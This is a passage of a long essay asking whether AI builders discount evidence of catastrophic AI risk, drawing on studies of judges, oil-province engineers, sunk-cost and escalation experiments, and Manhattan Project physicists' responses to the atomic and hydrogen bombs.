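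In the first experiment, with 397 people, readers who took offence were much more likely to say that the question could not be answered with data, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.70, but their offence had almost no relationship with how confusing they found the writing. The experiments concern moral offence, which can arise without any threat to a person's place in a group.

Still, some AI builders also complain that data cannot settle the question. They say nobody can estimate the probability of human extinction, because nothing like it has happened before. That is a reasonable view, but a reader offended by the evidence would say the same. One could test for this bias by checking whether the same builder objects as strongly to a forecast he likes, such as a date by which AI will have cured most cancers.

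### Water containers in the desert

The study of judges comes closer to the design the objection calls for, because it varied what a verdict meant to people's groups but kept the legal question the same. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues asked 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public to rule on two invented cases.

In one case, the defendants had left 400 reusable water containers in a desert wildlife preserve on the Mexican border, where the law forbade depositing "junk" or other debris. Half the participants read that the defendants were aid workers who had left the water for people entering the country illegally. The other half read that they were construction workers who were building a fence to keep such people out and meant to drink the water themselves. In the other case, a police officer had leaked confidential information to a family-planning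 centre, and the question was whether he had a defence if he did not know that the law forbade the leak. In one version the centre offered abortion services, and in the other it was a religious centre that counselled against abortion.

These details have no legal relevance, but they affected the public's verdicts. Among people who favour clear social ranks and dislike collective interference, 77% ruled that the aid workers had broken the law and 41% that the construction workers had. Among people who favour equality and shared responsibility, the figures were 52% for the aid workers and 74% for the construction workers. Averaged over both cases, members of the public were about 22 percentage points more likely to find a violation when that verdict suited their values.

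The figure was 2 points for lawyers and −5 for judges. The judges' figure is slightly in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts, but neither differs reliably from zero. Most lawyers and judges of every outlook found no littering, regardless of who had left the water, and most found the officer guilty, regardless of which centre he had helped. The law students were in between, at 12 points, but the margin of error was too wide to say for certain that they were biased.

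When the researchers asked how dangerous global warming or the legalisation of marijuana was, judges and lawyers divided according to their values much as everyone else did. Kahan and colleagues conclude that professional training helps people resist identity-protective cognition, but only on the kind of question the training is for. They compare professional judgment to skill at chess. A strong player has seen thousands of positions and notices at once what matters in a new one, and an experienced lawyer likewise notices the wording of the statute and pays little attention to who the defendants are. They argue that this perception stays accurate because experts review their successes and failures.

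The finding calls for some caution because the judges were volunteers, most of them recruited through judicial conferences, and they knew that the study was about legal reasoning, which may have made them more careful to be impartial. The data fit a true effect of zero about twenty times better than an effect of 10 points, but only about three times better than an effect of 5 points, so a mild bias is still possible. The researchers also describe themselves as a group of lawyers and one judge, and the finding reflects well on their profession. That is no reason to reject the numbers, but Kahan's own theory is a reason for people from another field to replicate the study.

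For AI, the result suggests looking at what builders get feedback on. They find out within days whether a training run has worked, and they learn from embarrassing mistakes that a model can score well on a test because the answers had leaked into its training data. A builder's training may well protect her judgement on a narrow question, such as whether an experiment on deception measured what it was supposed to measure. But nobody has made many forecasts about whether humanity will lose control of AI and seen how they turned out, so there is no reason to expect a builder's expertise to guard against bias on that question any better than a judge's does on climate change. If so, builders and equally skilled outsiders should largely agree about a study's methods and disagree more about how worried to be.

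The comparison between students and lawyers also complicates the prediction that veterans will respond less to alarming evidence than newcomers do. In the legal cases, the students showed signs of bias but the experienced professionals did not. Both patterns could hold in AI. A veteran might judge a study's methods more fairly than a newcomer would and still resist the conclusion that her field is dangerous.

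The most important difference between judges and AI builders is what was at stake. The researchers tested whether loyalties from outside the law, such as views on abortion and immigration, affected judges' legal work. They did not ask judges to weigh evidence that courts do great harm, which would have been the equivalent of asking builders about extinction risk. Training that keeps politics out of professional judgement does not necessarily keep out pride in the profession.

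### Engineers in an oil province

In Alberta, the centre of Canada's oil production, a profession faced evidence against its own industry. Lefsrud and Meyer (2012), in *Science or Science Fiction?*, analysed survey answers about climate change from 1,077 professional engineers and geoscientists. The respondents belonged to the province's professional association and included petroleum company staff and government regulators.

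Lefsrud and Meyer found that professionals working in an oil economy held five distinct positions on climate change. The largest group, about 36%, held that it was happening and that humans were the main cause. The next largest, about 24%, held that the changes were part of a normal natural cycle. Others cared most about the economic cost of regulation, or saw little point in acting. Working in an oil economy therefore did not make all of these professionals deny that burning oil warms the planet.

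According to the University of Alberta's *Survey reveals fault lines in climate change debate* (2013), some of the professionals relied on their education and expertise to present themselves as experts on the subject while attacking the credibility of people who disagreed, including members of their own profession. An engineering degree is not a qualification in climate science, but it is a technical qualification, which makes it easy to feel entitled to an opinion. The evidence from judges suggests that training should not be expected to help here, because the question is close to the professionals' expertise but outside it.

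The survey cannot show what caused anyone's opinion, because it recorded opinions at one time and engineers were not randomly assigned to oil companies. A geologist who already doubted that humans were warming the planet may have been more willing to work in petroleum. She may also have had honest scientific reasons for her doubt, since geologists study large climate changes that happened before humans existed. Members with strong opinions were probably more likely to respond, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the views of the whole profession.

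AI builders, like the Alberta engineers, are divided. Some signed *Pacing the Frontier*, some regard such warnings as science fiction, and surveys of AI researchers find a wide range of opinion. Researchers therefore cannot use identity-protective cognition to predict that builders in general will play down the danger. They must first find out which group a particular builder wants to belong to and what that group thinks. Someone whose friends all work on AI safety will find it easier to tell them that the risk is serious than that it is exaggerated, while a founder among investors who see the warnings as an excuse for regulation will find it easier to say that the risk is exaggerated.

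The theory predicts that builders' estimates of the danger will cluster by company and social circle more than their technical knowledge would explain. It also predicts that people who change circles will change their estimates, including those who move from an alarmed circle to a relaxed one. Researchers could test both predictions, but clustering alone would not be enough to support the theory, since people choose friends and employers who already agree with them. Changes among people who switched circles would be stronger evidence, especially if they switched for reasons unrelated to their views on the danger.

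People's views on whether AI could cause human extinction have probably become a sign of group loyalty in some places and not in others. Kahan's examples of protected beliefs come from conflicts between whole political cultures, and he and his colleagues stress that few factual questions reach that state. In a laboratory where people can disagree about the risk and stay friends, someone building AI loses little by changing her mind, and the theory gives no reason to expect her to resist the evidence. Identity-protective cognition is more likely where colleagues would treat her as a traitor for changing her mind.

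## Does a long investment in a line of work make people slower to leave it?

Someone who has spent twenty years building AI may find it hard to leave because of those years, even if her colleagues would forgive her for changing her mind. The years are a sunk cost, meaning time, money or effort that has been spent and can't be recovered. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) illustrates the idea with two friends who have tickets to a football game on the night of a blizzard. One won his ticket in a radio contest and would rather stay home. The other paid twelve dollars and wants to go so as not to waste it. But the twelve dollars are gone whether or not he goes, so the money is no reason to go or to stay home.

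A rational person compares only the future benefits and costs of each option. Suppose staying in a job will bring benefits worth B at a cost of C, and leaving will bring benefits worth b at a cost of c. She should stay if B − C is larger than b − c. If she has already spent S on the job, subtracting S from both sides doesn't change which is larger.

### What twenty years are worth

Ruth has worked on AI for twenty years and has fifteen left before she retires. A group that studies crop diseases offers her a job. She scores each future year by everything she cares about, including her salary, how interesting the work is and how much good it does. A year in AI scores 10. In the new job she would score 4 a year for three years as a beginner, then 11 a year because she thinks the work is more useful. Staying totals 150 points and moving totals 144 (12 + 132), so she should stay.

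Then she concludes that her work is making it more likely that people lose control of AI, and takes a point off the value of each year she would spend on it. Staying now comes to 135, so she should move. If she takes 20 points off the new job because moving would "throw away" twenty years, and stays for that reason, she has made the sunk-cost error, because staying wouldn't get those years back either.

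Ruth's past years do matter, because they are why she is worth 10 points a year in AI and only 4 as a beginner elsewhere. If she moved, she would lose the skills, income and standing that don't transfer, but she has already included that loss in her three poor years. If she also subtracts something for the wasted years, she counts the loss twice.

A colleague with Ruth's scores and the same worry, but only five years left to work, gets 45 points for staying and 12 + 22, or 34, for moving. He should stay, at least if the point a year is a fair measure of the danger. Veterans may therefore have good reasons to leave AI less often than newcomers, and a low rate of departure among them is not evidence that sunk costs are holding them. Nor does it show that they underrate the danger, since the colleague should stay even though he shares Ruth's worry.

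It is harder to say whether regret should count. Arkes and Blumer think people carry on mainly because stopping would mean admitting that they had wasted something. If Ruth would grieve over her old career for a decade, that grief lies in the future and should count in her decision. But people can easily overestimate how long their regret will last, and a few years of one person's regret would matter little compared with a serious danger to everyone else.

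### Ski trips, theatre seats and a plane

Arkes and Blumer asked 61 students to imagine that they had bought a $100 ticket for a ski trip to Michigan and then a $50 ticket for a ski trip to Wisconsin, and that they expected to enjoy the Wisconsin trip more. Both trips were on the same weekend, and it was too late to return either ticket. The rational choice is Wisconsin, but 33 of the students picked Michigan.

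Another of their experiments weakens this famous result. In it, students were told they had won a free trip and could choose between the same two destinations, with the Michigan trip worth $100 and the Wisconsin trip $50. They had paid nothing, so they had no sunk cost, yet 44 of 86 picked Michigan. Arkes and Blumer were testing whether the effect depends on people spending their own money, and found no difference. A simpler reading is that many students took the higher price as a sign of a better trip, despite what the story told them. If so, sunk costs may have had little to do with either result.

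They also ran an experiment at the Ohio University theatre, where the first 60 people to ask for a season ticket were randomly assigned to pay the full $15 or get a discount of $2 or $7. After excluding six people who came as couples, they found that those who had paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets for the first five plays, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. Once everyone had a ticket, the price should not have affected how often they went. The evidence is weak, because each group had fewer than twenty people and the differences were only just significant on a one-sided test. The gap also disappeared in the second half of the season. The effect may not fade this way in a career, because people add to their investment every year.

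In the experiment closest to a career, students imagined running an airline company that had spent $10 million developing a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90% complete, a rival began selling a faster and cheaper plane. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last 10% of the money to finish. Another 60 students read that the rival was already selling its plane when an employee suggested using the company's last $1 million to start developing one invisible to radar, and only 10 of them agreed.

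Arkes and Blumer noticed that a $1 million plane might seem inferior, so they reran the second story with $10 million. Again 10 of 60 said yes. This does not fully answer the objection, because only the students with a sunk cost could get a $10 million plane by spending another $1 million, while the others had to pay full price for whatever they got. Finishing something that is nearly done is often a good bargain from that point on, for reasons unrelated to avoiding waste.

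Arkes and Blumer also asked students to estimate the plane's chance of financial success. Those who had already spent $10 million put it at 41 out of 100, and those who had spent nothing put it at 34. This matters more for AI than the decision to carry on, because it suggests that investment can change people's beliefs about the future as well as their actions. But the comparison group was judging the $1 million plane, and it is reasonable to give a cheaper product a lower chance. Arkes and Blumer did not repeat the estimates with the price corrected. They also could not tell whether the optimism led people to invest or followed from the decision to invest.

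In another of their stories, the owner of a printing company can buy a bankrupt competitor's excellent press for $10,000. Among students who imagined that they had just spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, 49 of 64 would buy it. Among those who imagined that they had just spent the $200,000 on a press of their own, 43 of 81 would, although the competitor's press offered the same proportional improvement over the one they had. Some explained that they already had a good press that had cost a lot. An AI builder might likewise be unenthusiastic about a safer way of building AI because it would make her own methods obsolete, even if she had no doubts about the danger.

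### A company with two divisions

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because one is responsible for starting it. The psychologist Barry Staw introduced the idea in 1976, in an experiment with 240 business students at the University of Illinois. One group read about a company in decline and chose which of its two divisions would get $10 million for research and development. They then learned how the divisions had done over the next five years and divided another $20 million between them. Some students learned that their chosen division had recovered while the other sank further, and others learned the reverse. A second group saw the same results and also divided the $20 million, but read that a different manager had made the first decision.

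Students who had made the first choice themselves gave their division 64.8% of the new money after seeing bad results, and 46.0% after seeing good results. The difference was smaller among students who had inherited the decision. Staw argued that people were defending themselves, since putting in more money implies that the first decision was right.

Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*, pointed out that none of this shows the students chose badly. The students knew each division's past sales and profits but not what another dollar would earn in either, so one could make a sensible case for the struggling division or the recovering one. Armstrong and colleagues ran seven comparisons with 365 students in all, using Staw's materials but changing the investment to advertising or product design. In five comparisons, students who saw bad results gave their division slightly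 less than those who saw good results.

Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021, *Economics and Business Review*) ran a Polish version of Staw's original experiment with 365 participants and also found no escalation. Participants gave more money to whichever division was doing better, and it made no difference whether they had made the first decision. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment more closely, with a plan fixed in advance and 400 participants recruited online. The table gives the share of the new money that people put into the division they had chosen themselves.

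| | After bad results | After good results |
|---|---|---|
| Staw (1976) | 64.8% | 46.0% |
| Armstrong and colleagues, average of seven comparisons | 54.1% | 55.2% |
| Dhanda and colleagues | 42% | 57% |

These tests have given little support to the idea that failure makes people commit more. They have given more support to the idea that personal responsibility does. In the 2025 experiment, people who had made the first choice gave that division $8.4 million after bad results, compared with $7.0 million from people who had inherited the choice. After good results the figures were $11.5 million and $9.0 million. So people favoured their own choice at least as much when it was succeeding as when it was failing.

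That pattern may fit AI better than Staw's does, because AI is not failing by the measures its builders use. The models improve every few months, and some of the best-known warnings are that they are dangerous *because* they are becoming so capable. The equivalent of Staw's participants would be builders whose systems had stopped working. People who have worked on AI for twenty years are closer to the participants who chose a division and watched it do well, and in the 2025 experiment those participants were the most committed of all.

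### Whose decision it was

People who make a choice usually prefer it, whereas people who inherit one may have preferred the alternative. Responsibility for a choice could therefore make people more likely to favour it again even if they feel no need to defend themselves. Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, note that a large 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues found only a small effect of such preferences, too small to explain the whole effect of responsibility. The same meta-analysis found no more escalation in experiments where people really made the first decision than in those that merely assigned it to them, which is odd if the need to defend one's own decision is the cause.

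Doerflinger and colleagues tested whether people are slower to quit when they made the earlier investment themselves. Participants played a simplified poker game against a computer and could win real money. In each round, a player could pay to uncover another card or drop out and keep the remaining points. The first card cost 10 points, and each further card cost twice as much as the last. In half the rounds, the computer made the early bets for the player. The 51 players in the first experiment were more likely to keep paying after their own bets than after the computer's, even after accounting for their chance of losing. In two further experiments, players still bet more when they were responsible for the initial bets, even when the researchers also measured whether players had liked those bets. This was true even when the comparison was with bets placed optimally by an algorithm, which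 suggests that players were not simply continuing with good hands.

The study also found that players who had not made the earlier bets were more likely to drop out too soon. If the same holds for AI, an outsider with nothing invested is not necessarily the right standard for judging a builder, because an outsider may give up too easily on something worth doing.

It is less clear how responsibility affects what people believe. Schultze et al. (2012) found that people responsible for a choice that had gone wrong did not look for good news, even in a replication much larger than the original experiment. But once they had the information, they judged it in a way that favoured investing again, and this bias explained part of their greater commitment. If AI builders behave similarly, they would read papers about dangerous AI but give them too little weight, as Tomas did with the study of deception.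 This bias would be stronger in people who had started a line of research than in equally experienced colleagues who had joined it later.

Such people should also be easy to find in AI, because it is a young industry and many of its founders still work in it. But responsibility has not mattered in every experiment. In another of their experiments, Dhanda and colleagues asked 568 Americans to imagine a $10 bet on whether a bus would arrive soon. Some had made the bet themselves, and others had taken it over from a friend. Earlier research had found that people who made the bet themselves were keener to continue, but this experiment did not find that difference.

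### When the effect shrinks

Taken together, 98 measurements from past experiments give clear evidence that sunk costs influence people. The size of this effect depends on the kind of decision. When people decide whether to use something they have paid for, such as a theatre ticket, the effect weakens with time. It is also weaker in older adults than in younger ones, which is a reason to doubt that past investment must influence a sixty-year-old professor more than a graduate student.

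Many of these experiments use imaginary money, and people may behave differently with their own. According to the review in Economics and Business Review, Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) found that participants showed the usual effect in imaginary scenarios, but when the same people actually had to invest, having already spent more made them less willing to go on.

Sunk costs can affect real choices even when one option is plainly worse. In an experiment reported in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020), people earned a lottery ticket by doing a task and could then swap it for a better one for free, but 23% kept the worse ticket. About a third of this reluctance came from the endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more because they own it. Most people did swap, though, and giving up a lottery ticket is a much smaller step than giving up a profession.

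A career is mostly an investment of effort and time, and the evidence for sunk-cost effects is weaker for these than for money. In 2009 Cunha and Caldieraro reported that people who had put more mental work into a first choice were less willing to switch to a better option. FORRT's *Sunk‐Cost Effects on Purely Behavioral Investments*, a page in an online record of replications, lists three later attempts to replicate this result, all of which failed. Bogdanov et al. (2026) describe a continuing debate over whether mental effort produces sunk-cost effects reliably, or at all. The marketing researcher Dilip Soman argued in 2001 that people find it harder to keep track of time than money, and so more readily ignore time they have already spent. He also thought that teaching people to count time like money would bring the effect back. Petrov et al. tested this idea and found no support for it.

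These experiments involve minutes of effort, and nobody can randomly assign people to spend twenty years on something. They cannot rule out that decades of work affect people in a way that a quarter of an hour does not. But the argument that builders stay because of the years they have put in rests mostly on analogy.

Armstrong and colleagues mention earlier studies in which people increased their investment at first but stopped after repeated bad news. Someone who invests in a failing product can see its losses in the accounts every quarter, but someone who builds AI gets no such reports on whether people will keep control of it. Minor incidents give some warning, but she can read each one as a fault that engineers will fix. If sunk costs do influence builders, feedback may do little to weaken that influence.

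A direct test would remove the real losses people face when they change fields. Researchers could find builders who rate the danger equally highly, some with three years in AI and some with twenty, and offer them work elsewhere at the same pay and seniority, with time to retrain. If the veterans still turned the offer down more often, sunk costs would be a plausible reason, but so would enjoyment of the work, since people who have stayed for twenty years probably like it more than the average newcomer does.

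### Waiting for the funerals

A scientist can also invest in an idea. The physicist Max Planck wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth gains acceptance because its opponents die and a new generation grows up familiar with it, not because the opponents are persuaded. If he was right, scientists whose careers rest on a view seldom abandon it, and there would be little point in waiting for senior AI builders to change their minds.

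Hull, Tessner and Diamond (1978), in *Planck's Principle*, tested the saying on the reception of Darwin's theory. They examined when British scientists who were already adults when *On the Origin of Species* came out in 1859 accepted that species evolve. Those who still rejected evolution ten years later were older on average, which partly supports Planck. But age explained less than a tenth of the variation in acceptance, and many older scientists accepted evolution. The geologist Charles Lyell, who had argued against it in his best-known book for more than thirty years, accepted it in a new edition in the late 1860s, when he was about seventy.

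Age is also only a rough measure of investment. A younger man who had just published a book arguing that species do not change had much more to lose by agreeing with Darwin than an elderly botanist who had never written about the origin of species.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, and compared their specialities with similar ones whose leading figures had lived. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published less in the speciality, while researchers who had never worked with that scientist published about 8% more. The newcomers' papers were unusually likely to become highly cited, and drew on a different body of earlier research.

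The result supports part of what Planck wrote, since new ideas did arrive after the stars died. But Azoulay and colleagues measured who entered the field, not whether the star had been stubborn. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure, and they might have been just as reluctant if that person had been ready to listen. Whether a field changes course therefore doesn't always show whether its members are willing to change their minds.

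McDiarmid and colleagues (2021), in *Psychologists update their beliefs about effect sizes after replication studies*, asked research psychologists to estimate the size of various effects before and after the release of results from four large projects that repeated well-known experiments. The psychologists changed their estimates about as much as they had said they would, but less than Bayes' rule would require of someone who fully trusted the results.

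If careers made people resist evidence, psychologists with a personal investment in an effect should have changed their beliefs less than others, but the researchers found no sign of that. They also found no sign that psychologists criticized a replication more when doing so would have protected their earlier opinion. This is the most direct evidence in this area against the claim about builders, because it concerns trained researchers judging real evidence in their own field. It is not decisive, because failing to find an effect of investment does not prove that none exists, and by then psychologists had seen so many famous results fail that giving one up had become fairly normal. Changing their beliefs less than Bayes' rule predicts may also have been reasonable, since a reader who doubts that a replication was done well should be less swayed by it.

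The Loss-of-Confidence Project, which the psychologist Julia Rohrer and colleagues reported in 2021, invited psychologists to explain publicly why they no longer believed one of their own published findings, on condition that they took responsibility for the error. Thirteen did. In a separate survey of several hundred scientists, 44% said they had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, and fewer than a fifth of those had made it public. Scientists who had lost confidence in a finding may have been more likely to respond, so the true share could be lower than 44%.

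These scientists had stopped believing in their work and mostly kept quiet about it, rather than talking themselves into defending it. AI builders who express no alarm in public may also have a good deal of private doubt, so researchers who want to know what builders think about the danger will need to ask them in confidence.

### A finding or a whole field

A psychologist who concludes that an effect she reported isn't real can start studying another the next day. She keeps her skills, her salary and most of her friends, and colleagues may admire her honesty. Her standards as a scientist require her to change her mind, so giving up the finding is part of doing her job well.

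Concluding that one's field does harm is very different from admitting an error in a paper. Ruth's results may all be correct, and if she is right about the danger, they are part of the problem. If she acts on her conclusion, she loses much of what she has built up, and even if she only says it aloud, she passes judgement on the work of everyone around her. A builder's record of admitting errors in his papers is therefore a poor guide to how he would respond to evidence that he should not be writing them.

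None of the four studies of scientists tested whether people can reach that second conclusion. The naturalists who accepted evolution remained naturalists, and the outsiders who moved into a dead scientist's speciality thought it worth entering. McDiarmid and colleagues asked about the sizes of effects, and respondents could accept any size without questioning psychology. The Loss-of-Confidence Project comes closest because its contributors publicly admitted their own faults, but these were errors rather than harms.

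The sunk-cost experiments are closer in one way, because participants had to decide whether to stop altogether. But the imaginary airline president risked only the company's money, and the poker players risked a few euros. Neither shows what people do when the work they are good at may kill others. Evidence for that has to come from people who have been in that position, such as the physicists who kept working on the atomic bomb after the defeat of Germany, which they had feared would build one first.

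## What did nuclear physicists do when they saw what they had built?

Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, continued, and in August American aircraft destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with its bombs. Some of the physicists wrote down their views while they were still working on the project, so readers can compare those views with what they did and with what they said decades later.

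The physicists could not deny that the bomb was dangerous, but they could disagree about whether using it would set off an arms race, whether it would make later wars less likely, and whether physicists should concern themselves with such questions. The evidence on these questions was ambiguous, so motivated reasoning is most likely to be found there. AI builders have more room for it, because losing control of a model would be an accident, whereas everyone who worked on the bomb knew it was meant to kill.

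### Warnings from Chicago

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist, helped to start the project. According to *The Atomic Bomb*, a teaching guide, he wrote most of the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein told President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb was possible and that Germany might be working on one. Wellerstein (2012), in *Martian perspectives*, traces Szilard's campaign for a harmless demonstration of the bomb back to the summer of 1942, before the project was properly under way.

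In July 1945 Szilard circulated a petition at the project's Chicago laboratory. His first version, *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President* (1945), asked Truman not to use the bomb at all in that phase of the war. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), accepted that Truman might have to use it if the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, Szilard warned colleagues that they would have far less excuse for silence than the Germans who had not protested against the Nazis.

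In their petition, Szilard and his 69 co-signers explained that they had feared an atomic attack on the United States, and that the defeat of Germany had removed that danger. The petition was a considered judgement, because Szilard's reason for wanting the bomb no longer applied, while his view of what it could do had not changed.

Seven scientists at the same laboratory, Szilard among them, had sent the government a longer warning in June. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote that earlier scientists could disclaim responsibility for how others used their discoveries, but that the danger was now too great for them to do the same. They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, in August 1949. They proposed showing the bomb to representatives of other countries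 in a desert or on a barren island before anyone used it in war.

They also replied to the sunk-cost argument that Congress and the public would want a return on the money spent. They pointed out that the country had large stocks of poison gas it did not use, so the public could understand that a weapon might exist only for an extreme emergency. People who had given years to the bomb could evidently see that past spending was no reason to use it. But they did not propose to stop making bombs. If international control proved impossible, they wanted to delay revealing the weapon, partly so that the United States could build a larger stockpile first. According to Arms Control Wonk (2011), Secretary of War Henry Stimson and his advisers, including Los Alamos director J. Robert Oppenheimer, found the recommendations unpersuasive.

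Objecting was probably easier in Chicago than at Los Alamos. The Chicago laboratory had finished most of its share of the work, while Los Alamos was rushing to test the first bomb that July. At least 12 of the 70 people who signed the petition worked in biology or health and had no part in designing the weapon. The absence of other signatures does not show support for using the bomb. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, many people at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium, were willing to sign before military authorities halted the petition. The museum adds that the petition never gained ground at Los Alamos, partly because the physicist who brought it there decided not to circulate it.

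### Leaving before the end

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, left before the war in Europe ended. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay he published in 1985, describes a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, said that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. This shocked Rotblat, because thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany. According to his account reproduced in *Joseph Rotblat*, he was unhappy with the work but stayed for another nine months because he could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut. When he learned towards the end of 1944 that they had given up on a bomb, he resigned. He went into medical physics and spent much of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons.

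In *Retrospective*, an obituary of Joseph Rotblat, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb. Rotblat had worked on the bomb because he feared Germany would build one first, and he left when that reason no longer applied. Many of his colleagues had given the same reason, so he asked why they had not left too.

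The most common reason for continuing was curiosity. These scientists wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and meant to wait until after the test to join the debate over the bomb's use. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped but feared that taking a stand alone would hurt their careers. According to Rotblat, these groups together were a minority, and most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

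According to Rotblat, the scientists who feared for their careers still thought the project was wrong but stayed anyway. This fits poorly with dissonance theory, which predicts that many of them would persuade themselves it was right. They resemble Priya, the builder who admits the danger and changes nothing, except that they had a reason for staying.

Rotblat's account has serious limits as evidence. He left the project seven months before the test and several months before Germany surrendered, so he did not see how his colleagues reacted to either. He gathered some of their reasons in conversations much later, when many of them knew that history might judge them. His claim that most had no scruples is an impression, and they may have had scruples that they did not voice. Franck and colleagues wrote that they had feared a German bomb until the last day of the war in Europe, so some of those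 who stayed in early 1945 may still have been motivated by that fear, which Rotblat had lost.

Secrecy also distorted the record. Security officers forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving, and he agreed to say he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. If another scientist left for moral reasons under the same rule, the files may show only a family problem.

### Teller's letter

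Edward Teller, another Hungarian-born physicist and later the chief advocate of the hydrogen bomb, brought Szilard's petition to Los Alamos. Teller (1945), in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, told Szilard that he had decided to do nothing. He wrote that he had no hope of clearing his conscience, because the work was so terrible that no protest would save their souls. He said he had worked on the bomb because the problems interested him, not out of duty.

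He also argued that no agreement could outlaw a single weapon, so the only hope was to get rid of war altogether. He thought using the bomb in combat might help by showing everyone that the next war would be fatal. In his view, the scientists had made the bomb by a kind of accident, which gave them no special right to decide how to use it. He wanted them to press for an end to secrecy and leave the decision to the people.

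Teller's argument depended on the bomb being terrifying, so he was not denying the danger. His letter is an unusually candid justification, because he admitted to a motive unrelated to its arguments. The public could decide only if it knew about the bomb before the government dropped it, but Teller accepted secrecy for as long as the military situation required it. His principle that the public should decide therefore had no effect on the decision Szilard was writing about.

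The surviving texts differ by one word. Wellerstein quotes a copy from Oppenheimer's papers in which Teller says that if Szilard convinced him, he "should keep working". The version on the Atomic Archive website has "quit" instead of "keep". "Quit" makes more sense, because Teller had just written that a sense of duty could keep him out of such work, and Wellerstein takes him to mean that moral objections could have stopped him. But a reader who saw only the copy with "keep" could easily think Teller held the opposite view.

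His later accounts differ from the letter in larger ways. In a 2001 memoir, written when he knew how far the Soviet Union had got with its own bomb, he said that he no longer thought it terrible to have helped release this power, and that doing so had been the scientists' job. He also said that Szilard had been right about their special responsibility. He sometimes claimed to have opposed the bombing of Hiroshima, which the letter contradicts. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he told an interviewer that Oppenheimer had talked him out of supporting the petition and that he was ashamed of having given in. That may well be true, since he sent Oppenheimer a copy of the letter with a note saying that they agreed on the main points. But in the letter he presents the reasons as his own.

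Soviet progress was a real reason to think better of the work, so he may have honestly changed his mind about it. His changed memory of his own conduct is harder to defend, because later events could not alter what he had thought about Hiroshima in July 1945.

### The hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms, while a hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to ignite the fusion of light ones. Designers can make a hydrogen bomb's explosion almost as large as they like by adding cheap fuel. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, Teller and others called for an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb.

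In October that year the General Advisory Committee (1949), which Oppenheimer chaired and which advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, opposed developing the hydrogen bomb. It thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing one within five years. Six members, including Oppenheimer, wrote that such a bomb might become a weapon of genocide and "should never be produced". Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "an evil thing" and proposed that the United States invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. All of them still wanted to keep nuclear weapons, and in the same report they asked for work on increasing the supply of bomb material and for more atomic weapons for battlefield use.

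President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead in January 1950. The design everyone had in mind at the time turned out to be hopeless, but early in 1951 Stanislaw Ulam and Teller found one that was almost certain to work. Oppenheimer supported it warmly.

Taken literally, the 1949 statement gave Oppenheimer no grounds to do so. A weapon that threatens the human race is no less dangerous once someone has worked out how to build it, and the committee had already thought that it would probably work. Oppenheimer explained himself in 1954, at a hearing into whether he could keep his security clearance. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) is an abridged transcript of that hearing. He said that with the later technical knowledge, the committee would have seen that it was almost hopeless to keep the weapon out of enemy hands, and should then have recommended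 going "full steam". His argument is reasonable, because restraint by one country is worth much less if its rival will soon find the same design. He also said that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it, which is close to the motive Teller had confessed to in 1945.

Oppenheimer had changed his mind, but his testimony at the hearing is weak evidence of why. One accusation was that he had kept people from working on the hydrogen bomb, so he had reason to make his opposition sound limited and technical. Under cross-examination, which Time printed in *The Oppenheimer Case* (1954), he conceded that the statement he signed had opposed the whole programme, not only a crash version. He also told the board that the prospect of using such weapons on a massive scale against cities had always bothered him. This is more believable because it cannot have helped his case.

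### Bethe's reasons

Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, refused when Teller invited him to work on the hydrogen bomb in October 1949. In *Hans Bethe's Interview (1982)*, published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he said that he had given the advisory committee his technical opinion and then volunteered that the bomb should not be built. By the summer of 1950 he was working on it. A year later he presented Teller's design to the committee, because Teller thought Oppenheimer and Rabi would find it more convincing from him.

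In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (1954), Hans Bethe testified that he had started work on the hydrogen bomb mainly in the hope of proving it impossible. Such a proof would have applied to the Soviet Union too, making both countries safer than any weapon could. Once the new design made the bomb very likely to work, he felt that the United States should have it first.

Bethe's plan to look for a proof that the hydrogen bomb was impossible made sense, but the same research could help him or his colleagues find a way to build it. When he failed to find that proof, he stayed on the project. The Korean War, which broke out in June 1950, may have made the work seem more urgent than it had the previous autumn.

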